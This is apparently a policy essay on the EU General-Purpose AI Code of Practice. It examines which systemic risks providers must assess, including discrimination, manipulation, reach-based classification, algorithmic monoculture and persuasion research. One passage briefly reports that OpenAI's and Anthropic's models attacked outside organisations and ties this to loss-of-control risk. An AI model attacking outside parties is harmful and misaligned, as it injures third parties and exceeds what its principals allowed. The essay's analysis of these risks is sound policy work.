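The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept automated AI research under loss of control. It moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, critical infrastructure and democratic processes. The change may have mattered less for democratic processes, since manipulation, one of the main threats to elections, stayed on the main list.

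Critics slightly overstated the case when they called the secondary list optional. The third draft required a company to select another systemic risk if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But companies did not have to define risk tiers, the levels of danger at which they would need to act, for these other risks. A company therefore had to decide in advance how much help with a biological weapon would be too much, but did not have to answer the equivalent question about discrimination.

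The final version of the Code partly reversed the change. Companies must now consider its examples when they look for systemic risks, and the new examples include public mental health and concentration of power. The final version also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of possible sources of systemic risk. However, a company can still drop discrimination from its assessment if it decides that discrimination lacks an essential characteristic of systemic risk.

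### Why the drafters shortened the list

In their notes to the third draft, the drafters said they had "sharpened" the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the remaining risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts the conduct of the largest technology platforms.

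The experts behind the chapter repeated the legal argument when the final version came out. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. They also wanted the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that these duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

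Convenience for companies also played a part. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from campaign groups and academics to Virkkunen, quotes an argument that the approach would make compliance "as easy as possible" because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The letter replies that only one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited makes a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's leave out bias and discrimination.

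A short list also has a practical advantage, apart from pleasing companies. A safety team that must study 20 risks may study all of them badly, and a poor evaluation of a model's skill with viruses could be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. This is a reason to prioritise some risks, but it does not show that these four should come first.

### The case for putting rights back

The campaigners' main legal objection is that the third draft applied the same test twice. A model is classed as having systemic risk because of its high-impact capabilities, and the draft then required each risk to be specific to those capabilities. CDT argues that meeting the first test should be enough, because such a model is likely to become the basis for many products and to spread existing problems more widely.

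The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. CDT also argues that it would be odd to make a company report such a breach but not look for the risk beforehand. The Commission can write its own technical rules if industry standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, so CDT finds it hard to see why a code with the same fault should be acceptable.

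The source lawmakers copied may be the best evidence of what they had in mind. According to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, recital 110 comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of international commitments for developers of advanced AI. That code covers harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Caroli helped to write the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, so she is likely to know where the recital came from.

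Several of the Act's lead negotiators made a similar point in a letter to Virkkunen in March 2025, writing that systemic risks can result from a model's large-scale use and not only from its high-impact capabilities. The letter is useful evidence of intent, but judges would give more weight to the wording that the Parliament and the Council adopted, which includes "specific to".

There are also fewer critics than the list of documents suggests. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European branch, which signed the campaigners' letter, and Harris signed it too. Their articles and the letter largely make the same argument.

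Recital 110 shows that discrimination can be a systemic risk, but not that every provider must treat it as one, because a recital cannot remove a condition from Article 3(65). The final chapter is consistent with both points, since companies must consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk but may conclude that it is not.

It is harder to explain why the four specified risks do not have to pass the same test each time. Weaker models can also help with cyberattacks and write persuasive lies, yet a signatory has to assess these dangers without first showing that its own model makes them worse. For discrimination, the signatory must first find that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters could defend the difference by citing the possible number of deaths or how quickly an attack can happen, which are reasons to worry more about some risks than others but are not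 part of the definition's test of specificity.

### Too many speculative risks, or too few real ones

Like the campaigners, Jernite wanted more attention to everyday harm, but his complaint was different. In his comments on the first draft, he argued that the list concentrated on remote dangers and almost entirely missed the most likely source of systemic harm, which was companies deploying immature models in unsuitable settings. He compared this with the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty security update disabled computers around the world. A model used to write code for critical software, or to decide who gets unemployment benefit, could cause disruption without anyone intending harm.

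He thought that three of the six categories of risk would arise mainly through malicious users. He called loss of control speculative and considered automated AI research at most a contributor to other risks. Cyber offence and discrimination seemed better grounded to him, but he doubted that developers could measure either well without knowing how people would use the model.

Jernite proposed grouping the list by how harm happens, into unsuitable use in critical settings, threats to information security that arise from scale, and abuse that AI makes much easier to carry out in bulk. Discrimination would come partly under the first group if one model's biases affected people in several services at once. For example, three products that share a model might turn down the same person for a flat, a loan and a job.

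Hugging Face went further after the third draft. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as a concrete danger but suggested moving the other three risks to the secondary list, at least until the next review. The company argued that small developers could not prove they had taken proper care with dangers for which scientists had no agreed tests, while large companies could afford to produce impressive-looking evaluations anyway.

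Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because its platform depends on people sharing open models. Its point about weak tests is still reasonable, but its dismissal of loss of control as close to science fiction is less convincing now. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since attacked outside organisations. Those attacks make it hard to argue against requiring companies to study whether people could permanently lose control of a model, though they do not prove that this could happen. Hugging Face also relied on a study of the biological risks of models available at the time, which cannot show what later models can do.

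Both sets of critics think the list favours the worries of large AI companies. CDT mainly wanted to add fundamental rights, and had already complained about a focus on theoretical safety risks in its comments on the first draft. Hugging Face instead wanted to remove most of the list. The final version met more of the campaigners' requests than Hugging Face's.

### When companies define their own risks

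Carey, who sees the Act's concept of systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty, argues that providers come to define the risks they are supposed to manage. The Act leaves the concept vague and the Code leaves the details to providers, who then decide what their duties cover. This problem would remain whichever risks the Code listed.

Under the chapter, a signatory compiles the list of risks, judges whether each one is systemic, writes the scenarios and sets the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If it decides early on that biased summaries are not specific to high-impact capabilities, it does not have to test for them later.

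External assessors may not catch a risk that the company leaves out. The third draft required them to examine only the risks the company had identified, as CDT complained. An assessor could check every test of cyber risk thoroughly without asking why discrimination was missing.

The arrangement is only partly self-regulation. A company cannot remove the four specified risks from its list, and it must take account of relevant information from the AI Office when compiling it. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. If the AI Office thinks a company has ignored an obvious systemic risk, it can ask for an explanation and use its other powers.

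Someone who knows the model also has to do the first assessment. The provider knows what went into the training data and can run tests before release, while the AI Office may not yet have access to the model. Carey's criticism therefore applies more to the provider's decision to drop a risk than to its search for risks. The AI Office could reduce the problem by publishing minimum tests for discrimination, or by requiring providers to use results from a weaker model to explain why they dropped each risk.

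Such rejections would otherwise be hard for outsiders to detect. CDT noted that the third draft required companies to publish information about systemic risks only where necessary to assess or reduce them. A group representing migrants, for example, might never learn that a company had considered the risk of biased job summaries and decided not to investigate.

### What two expert studies included

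Two studies led by Risto Uuk produced broader lists. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 86 papers selected from 1,781 documents and identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include discrimination, democracy, fundamental rights, the environment and harm to non-humans, as well as loss of control, security and warfare.

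*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures for reducing systemic risks. It covered four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. Only CBRN is also one of the Code's four specified risks, although the Code's harmful manipulation category covers some threats to democracy and its cyber offence category covers some threats to critical sectors.

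| | Taxonomy | Survey on reducing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Review of published research | Questionnaire for experts |
| Size | 86 papers, selected from 1,781 documents | 76 experts |
| Result | 13 categories of risk and 50 sources | Views on 27 measures for four kinds of risk |
| Place of discrimination | A category of its own | One of the four kinds of risk |

Neither study shows that the Code's list is wrong. The taxonomy treats systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and does not require them to be specific to frontier capabilities. It also reflects what researchers have written about, and they may write more about a danger that is easy to study than about a rarer, deadlier one.

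The survey asked the 76 experts how well different measures would work against four kinds of risk, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It did not ask which risks are systemic, so an expert could have rated a measure against bias highly while thinking that bias is not a systemic risk.

The survey is more relevant to whether model providers can do anything useful about discrimination. Three measures had more than 60 per cent agreement for all four kinds of risk: incident reports together with the sharing of security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The experts therefore saw a role for checks on the model itself, even for bias. That weakens the argument that discrimination is only a matter for the companies that build products, though the survey measured opinions, not whether the measures worked.

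### Sexualised images from Grok

The dispute gained a real case around the start of 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualised images. Grok's maker, xAI, had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright.

Each altered image harms a particular woman, who may have to explain it to her employer or parents, so in that sense the harm is localised. But these harms can accumulate. If thousands of people make such images, women may stop posting photos or leave public debate, even those whose own pictures nobody has altered.

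The final chapter gives child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as examples for the open search, so a signatory has to consider them. The risk they pose also has several of the contributing characteristics. It grows with reach, can happen within minutes and is very hard to reverse, because nobody can take back an image that strangers have already saved.

It is much less certain that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had already written about "nudifying" apps in March 2025, and such apps do not need one of the most advanced models. A better model may produce more convincing images, but the most important change was probably that anyone on a large social network could make and share such images without installing anything. A company using the narrow reading could therefore decide not to treat the risk as systemic. If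 the images came from a separate image model, it would also be unclear whether that model was in the systemic-risk class.

The Commission could act without answering these questions. In January 2026 it opened a case against X under the DSA to examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. Such images fall under several of the DSA's risk categories, whether or not a less advanced model could have made them.

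From 2 December 2026, a new ban in the AI Act addresses the tool more directly by prohibiting systems that generate such images. The ban has no minimum number of users or victims, so it covers small apps as well as large chatbots.

Together, the two laws cover much of what a company using the narrow reading could leave out in this case. But the DSA applied only because Grok was part of a very large platform, and the ban came almost a year after the images spread. A risk assessment before release might have prevented some of the images.

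### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters are therefore partly right that other laws deal better with many of these risks. CDT examined the laws the drafters named and found gaps in each. The table combines CDT's analysis with the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk rules | Makers and users of certain AI systems | Many products are not high-risk, and the rules do not apply yet |
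| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Its application to a trained model depends on the case |
| DSA's duties on systemic risk | Very large platforms and search engines | Models offered separately from such a service |
| DMA | Very large platforms that the Commission has named as gatekeepers | No duty to assess risks to fundamental rights |
| AI Act's ban on intimate images | AI systems that produce them | Other harms to fundamental rights |

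The high-risk rules look like the best alternative way to address discrimination, since they cover recruitment, credit and education. CDT argues that they will not address a fault in the underlying model, because the maker of a recruitment tool only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users information. This seems too pessimistic, since the maker could choose another model, hide applicants' names or test the tool's summaries before selling it.

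But if a hundred toolmakers do this separately, they repeat the same work and may all miss the same fault. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares general-purpose models to car engines, arguing that it makes more sense to set safety standards for an engine than to certify each type of car that uses it. The comparison has limits, because an engine does much the same thing in every car, while a model may be fair when it summarises medical letters and biased when it ranks tenants. Some tests only make sense in the finished product, though the provider could look for biases that are likely to appear in many products.

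The firms that build products with a model may also lack information about its biases. The third draft required model providers to document how they looked for biases in their training data, but not to share this documentation with those firms. A small software company would then have to find a bias that the provider might already know about.

The DSA has a similar weakness even where it applies. CDT cites an early analysis of the platforms' risk reports, which found that they focused more on what users posted than on the design of the services. A platform could assess hateful posts at length and barely mention the model that recommends or generates content.

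These laws may leave some cases unaddressed. Suppose a woman and a man with the same experience each ask a general chatbot what salary to request in a job interview, and it suggests €52,000 to her and €56,000 to him. The employer has not used AI, so the high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply. The chatbot is not a social network, and unless it counts as a very large search engine, the DSA's duties on systemic risk do not apply either. The GDPR might help if the chatbot used her personal data unfairly, and discrimination law might cover the chatbot as a service. But to use either law, she would first have to find out that the man received a different answer.

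## Can a widely used model without frontier capabilities pose systemic risk?

A chatbot harms a woman if it tells her to ask for €4,000 a year less than an equally experienced man. If only ten people use the chatbot, this makes no difference to the labour market, but if 30 million use it, the same advice could help to hold down women's pay across Europe. The model behind it need not be among the most advanced, since quite simple models can repeat a stereotype.

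This is an example of accumulation. A popular but ordinary model might also cause large-scale harm through correlated failure, when many organisations get the same wrong answer, or through dependence, when so many organisations rely on one service that its loss disrupts them all. Researchers have studied these three possibilities in very different ways, and counting a model's users helps to assess some of them much more than others.

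### Slight effects on millions of people

Röttger and colleagues make the legal case for taking reach into account. A chatbot influences what its users learn about a subject and how they see it, and their main concern is that these effects, even if slight for each person, could add up across millions of people to a change in society. Their examples include a model that tends to argue against regulating AI, one that falls back on gender stereotypes in stories, one that treats American customs as the norm, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change.

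They consider these risks less severe than those of the most capable models, and write that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are, whereas the risks from reach are "almost certainly" materialising now, through ordinary use and without anyone intending harm. This claim is an inference from two well-supported facts, that models have biases and that a great many people use them, but nobody has measured the resulting change in society.

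Experiments do support the first step, from a slanted answer to a changed opinion. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced people's social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this can happen even when the summaries are accurate. In a University of Washington experiment, a few messages from deliberately biased chatbots were enough to sway people's views, often by changing how a topic was framed (UW News, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*, 2025).

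It is less clear whether people can protect themselves. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that framed a debate about defence spending around particular values. Knowing more about AI beforehand made people slightly harder to influence, but recognising the bias did not. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who read the warning. Perhaps people are more guarded when told that a chatbot favours the other side than when they notice a bias themselves.

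Slight effects also add up only if they point in the same direction. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), most larger language models lean slightly to the left on average, so using several of them would not necessarily cancel out the bias. The paper also cites research on sycophantic chatbots, which agree with their users too readily. They endorsed users' opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people did when judging the same situation. This reinforces what each user already thinks, which may make quarrels harder to settle but need not move public opinion in one direction.

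In a hypothetical referendum with 30 million voters, 6 million ask the same chatbot about the issue beforehand, and its slant moves one in 200 of them from No to Yes. Those 30,000 switched votes change the gap between the two sides by 60,000, or 0.2 per cent of all votes cast. This would change the outcome only if the vote were extremely close. The same slant on a hundred subjects over ten years might matter more, but its effect would also be much harder to prove.

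### How to count a model's users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model, by giving it an input to which it responds. The AI Act's presumption about business users counts companies, which says little about how many people use a model. Under the proposal, each firm that offers access to a general-purpose model would report three figures every month:

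1. the registered users of its chatbot, app or website who sent the model more than a set number of requests;
2. the internet addresses that did so, where people can use the service without registering;
3. the customers who did so through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another.

The authorities would then add up the figures for each model. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 4 million registered users in the EU, another firm's free website adds 1.5 million internet addresses, and 20,000 customers use the model through an API. Firms that build apps on the API would also report their users, since one such app may have a million. If these firms report another 3 million users, the total is 8.52 million. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect that to make little difference.

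The count of monthly users must come from firms because the alternatives are poor. Downloads and social media mentions measure a model's popularity, not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys don't work well either, since ChatGPT users rarely know which model version produced an answer.

Röttger and colleagues use "provider" for any firm that gives people access to a model, even if another company developed it. A cloud company that hosts somebody else's open model would therefore have to report. They do not settle whether the Act allows the authorities to demand such reports.

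The proposal has two main thresholds, neither with an exact value yet. Firms would have to report once they passed the first, which would probably be in the thousands of users. The researchers think this would cover hundreds of firms. A model's reach would become relevant to its classification above the second threshold, which would probably be in the millions. The researchers expect a few models to have most of the users, so the second threshold should affect only the most widely used. Firms would start reporting several months before any extra duties applied, giving the authorities real figures for setting both thresholds.

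A threshold based on user numbers also has to specify how many requests make someone a user. Röttger and colleagues want the number to be more than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Monthly figures can move above and below the threshold, for example from 5.1 million users in May to 4.9 million in June. The researchers suggest that firms keep reporting until they can show that they no longer meet the threshold. A model's classification would need a similar rule, or its provider's duties could change from month to month.

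The definition leaves out indirect exposure, which is when people encounter a model's output without using the model. If 500 recruiters use a model to sort 2 million job applications, its reach is 500. That figure does not include the applicants, although they are the ones who may miss out on a job. Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because almost every internet user comes across AI-generated text or recommendations, and a count that included everybody would be useless.

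That is a good reason to exclude people who happen to read an AI-generated article, but a weaker reason to exclude job applicants. Employers, banks and benefits offices know how many applications they receive, so they could count the people a model helps them make decisions about. The study also sets aside the use of models in critical settings such as hospitals. Its measure suits a popular chatbot but would miss much of the harm that models can cause when organisations use them to judge people.

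### Five employers with the same blind spot

Suppose 100,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so on average all five would reject only one person. If all five use one model that makes the same errors every time, they all reject the same 10,000 people, or one in ten.

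| Wrong rejections per applicant | Applicants, if errors are independent | Applicants, if all five share one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 0 |
| Five | 1 | 10,000 |

Each column contains 50,000 wrong rejections in total. An inspector who checked each employer separately would always find an error rate of 10 per cent and could not tell the two situations apart. Sharing a model even increases the number of applicants who are never wrongly rejected. The harm lies in how the errors are distributed, because with a shared model every employer wrongly rejects the same 10,000 people.

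Computer scientists call this kind of shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can also lower the average quality of decisions, even if nothing unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that an algorithm produces for both.

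The drawback appears when the second firm hires. If both firms use the algorithm, the second has to take the next name on a list whose first name has already gone. With its own ranking, it would get a fresh opinion, and its first choice might still be available. Some invented scores for the average quality of each firm's new employee, out of ten, illustrate the result:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
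| Both use their own recruiters | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does (8.2 rather than 8.0, or 7.9 rather than 7.8). So both adopt it, and both end up with slightly worse employees than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm with this effect always exists, but not that every shared algorithm has it. An algorithm that was almost never wrong would outperform the recruiters even if both firms used it.

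The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That conclusion doesn't rule out harm to particular people, because a market can do well on average while the same people lose every time.

### Different models, similar mistakes

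Employers could try to avoid the problem by using different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this would help. They compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and how 71 models answered another 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 CVs fitted each of 30 jobs.

The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that correct answers would not count as evidence of similarity. In the set with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would choose the same one a third of the time. The models actually did so 60 per cent of the time. In the larger set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random guesses. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which probably explains part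 of the agreement, but an applicant rejected everywhere because of a shared mistake is harmed regardless of why the models share it.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If every employer switched to one of the most accurate models, errors could therefore become fewer but more alike.

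Kim and colleagues then simulated firms hiring for the same job, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent. If all the firms used one model, it would be 75 per cent. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model, but it did not make the firms' decisions independent. Some of the excluded applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

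In another of their simulations, however, sharing a model helped some applicants. There were 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy, and firms that lost a candidate could make an offer to someone else. Applicants who found a job ended up with employers they liked better when all the firms shared a model, because those it ranked highest had many offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to every firm. With a shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

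The number of jobs is fixed in that simulation, so somebody always fills them. Monoculture mainly changes who is left out, and whether it is the same people each time. This is more worrying if the people left out have something in common, such as their age.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for such a pattern in *Monocultural Biases*, which tested ten open models from ten companies. Each model had to choose between two invented job candidates, and the researchers varied the name and graduation date of one candidate to suggest a different race, sex or age. They covered 76 occupations and tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers.

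A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If the models had chosen at random, about 1 per cent of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6 per cent before post-training and 17.3 per cent afterwards. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what employers want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates, and the exclusion rate after post-training was 20.1 per cent for older candidates and 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

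These were not frontier models. The largest had 35 billion parameters, so by the usual formula its developer would have had to train it on almost 48 trillion tokens to reach the Act's compute threshold, about three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The experiment shows that fairly small models from unrelated companies can share a bias, although it used short profiles instead of full CVs, and real employers may use models differently.

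It also exposes a weakness in any rule applied to one model at a time. If ten models with 3 million users each share a bias against older applicants, none may have enough users to count as a systemic risk, though together they affect as many people as one model with 30 million users. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators run the same bias tests on different firms' systems and compare the results.

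### When a shared service stops

Many organisations can also fail together without anyone making a wrong decision. CrowdStrike's faulty security update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many computers by hand, and some airlines needed days to recover.

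The scale of the damage depended on who relied on the affected computers and how quickly they could manage without them, as well as on how many there were. A fault on 8.5 million games consoles would have been a nuisance. Advanced capabilities played no part, since the update was a small file with an ordinary programming error.

AI services have had outages too, with milder consequences. On 10 June 2025 an update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and for hours ChatGPT and the API that other firms use often returned errors. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT, X and many other services unavailable. Most people could wait or use something else, but doing so will become harder as firms build models into work that cannot be interrupted.

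In both cases the models themselves were sound. The first failure was in the computers that ran them, and the second was at a company that had not developed them. Neither would have affected a hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines. It is therefore doubtful that an outage is a risk of a general-purpose model in the sense of the AI Act, and rules on business continuity seem a better way to deal with it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already sets such rules for banks in the EU.

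CrowdStrike is a closer comparison for a fault in the model itself, which a developer could spread to thousands of products with one update. Such a fault might be worse than a computer crash in that it is harder to notice. A model that started to misread one type of blood test would still produce fluent, confident reports. A second supplier protects a hospital from an outage but, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, offers less protection from a mistake that both suppliers' models make.

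### Does persuasion need a frontier model?

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess. The requirement assumes that this risk is specific to the most capable models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of that assumption. Nearly 77,000 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

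Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained the later one further. On these figures, post-training can matter more than a hundredfold increase in compute.

The researchers also tried to make a small model more persuasive. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the Act's threshold. At each turn it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Outside estimates put GPT-4o's training compute well above the threshold.

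However, a much larger model chose among the small model's replies. It was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the experiment does not show that someone could have built the whole system from small models alone. That limitation is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because several models that anyone can download now match or exceed GPT-4o.

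Making many factual claims, true or not, persuaded people most. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point to the persuasive effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters included former world champions, and they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person.

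The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Weaker models can also produce 300 words in seconds, which suggests that they have much of the same advantage. The study did not test this, because all its models were at or near the frontier when it began.

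Capability does not explain all the differences in persuasiveness among leading models either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four of them in November 2025 and found xAI's Grok 4 the least persuasive.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

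A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage, and how often people have them is more important. The researchers point out that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. This favours looking at reach, because a fairly persuasive chatbot that 20 million people consult every week could change more minds than a more persuasive one that few people use. But the participants were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people may not want to discuss immigration with a chatbot for that long.

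### The case against classifying models by reach

The legal objection is the hardest to answer, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Röttger and colleagues stress that the risks that come from wide use can occur without such capabilities. This strengthens their policy argument but weakens their legal one, since the definition ties systemic risk to those capabilities.

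The research on correlated errors offers a partial reply, at least if "specific to" means "increased by". Suppose five employers use weak models that each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants, independently. About 32 good applicants in 100,000 are rejected by all five. If the employers switch to excellent models that wrongly reject only 5 per cent, but always the same people, the figure rises to 5,000. The better models make fewer mistakes, yet far more good applicants are rejected everywhere. Real models' errors do not overlap so completely, and the argument applies only to highly accurate models, so it does not show that a popular but mediocre model can pose systemic risk.

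Even if the Commission designated an ordinary model because of its reach, the provider could probably leave discrimination out of its assessment under the Code. Designation by reach would therefore achieve its purpose only with a change to the Code or a clear statement from the Commission.

Critics can also object that some of the duties would not fit. Röttger and colleagues accept that the duties to test a model by attacking it and to protect it from theft mainly address dangerous capabilities. Making a company guard a model that anyone can already download would be pointless. They think most of the other duties are general enough to work for bias, since a provider could, for example, include bias tests in its safety report. Lighter duties for widely used models without frontier capabilities would fit better still, but lawmakers would have to add them to the Act.

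Classifying models by reach could also burden smaller developers and the AI Office. A threshold of millions of users would exempt almost all small companies, but not a research group whose free model becomes unexpectedly popular in other firms' apps. The group might earn nothing from those users and have no way to correct the copies. The AI Office's evaluation unit is already small, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the office would need expertise in social effects as well as in security. The extra work might be modest, since the companies with the most popular chatbots also tend to develop the most advanced models. But then classification by reach would add fairly little, apart from covering the smaller, cheaper models that these companies may use for free services.

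Political bias raises a different problem, because a public authority would have to judge whether a model's answers were fair, and people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on a subject like immigration. Regulators could avoid part of this problem by testing for consistency. For instance, they could ask a model to assess the same tax plan twice, changing only the name of the party that proposed it. This would detect double standards without requiring anyone to define the political centre, but it would miss bias if the model left the same facts out of both answers.

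Platform law may already cover the most popular services. A chatbot that fell under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act might need two similar assessments, though the Commission could accept one document for both. The two laws no longer overlap when a model reaches people through many small products. If 5,000 apps with 10,000 users each run on the same model, 50 million people may receive the same slanted answers, but no single app is close to the size at which the platform rules begin to apply.

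## Can a model with few users pose systemic risk?

The measure of reach that Röttger and colleagues propose counts a model's users, so it works best when a model harms the people who use it. A chatbot's slanted answers, for instance, affect the people who asked the questions. But if one person uses a model to break into the company that runs a region's ambulance dispatch, the model's reach rises by only one, however many patients are left waiting, because the patients didn't use the model.

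### Ten million small losses or one large one

Suppose a popular chatbot gives poor advice about phone contracts, and ten million users lose €5 each in a year. Together they lose €50 million, and this is almost certain to happen. Another model has very few users, but one of them might use it for an attack that would cost €20 billion. The two can be compared by their expected harm, which for the attack is:

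expected harm = probability of the attack × size of the loss

| Chance of the attack in a year | Expected harm | Compared with the chatbot's €50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €200 million | Four times as much |
| 1 in 400 | €50 million | The same |
| 1 in 10,000 | €2 million | A twenty-fifth |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €20,000 | A 2,500th |

Two experts could disagree about which model to regulate first only because they disagree about how likely an event is. Past experience won't settle their disagreement, because capable models have existed for only a few years. If an event has not happened in *n* comparable years, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly probability is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1 in 400 at that confidence would take about 1,200 years without the event.

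Assessors therefore have to estimate the probability by combining separate estimates, such as how likely it is that someone tries, that the model's help is good enough and that the defences fail. If each of these three could be wrong by a factor of five, the result could be wrong by a factor of 125. With an estimate of 1 in 400, the true probability could then be anywhere between 1 in 50,000 and almost 1 in 3.

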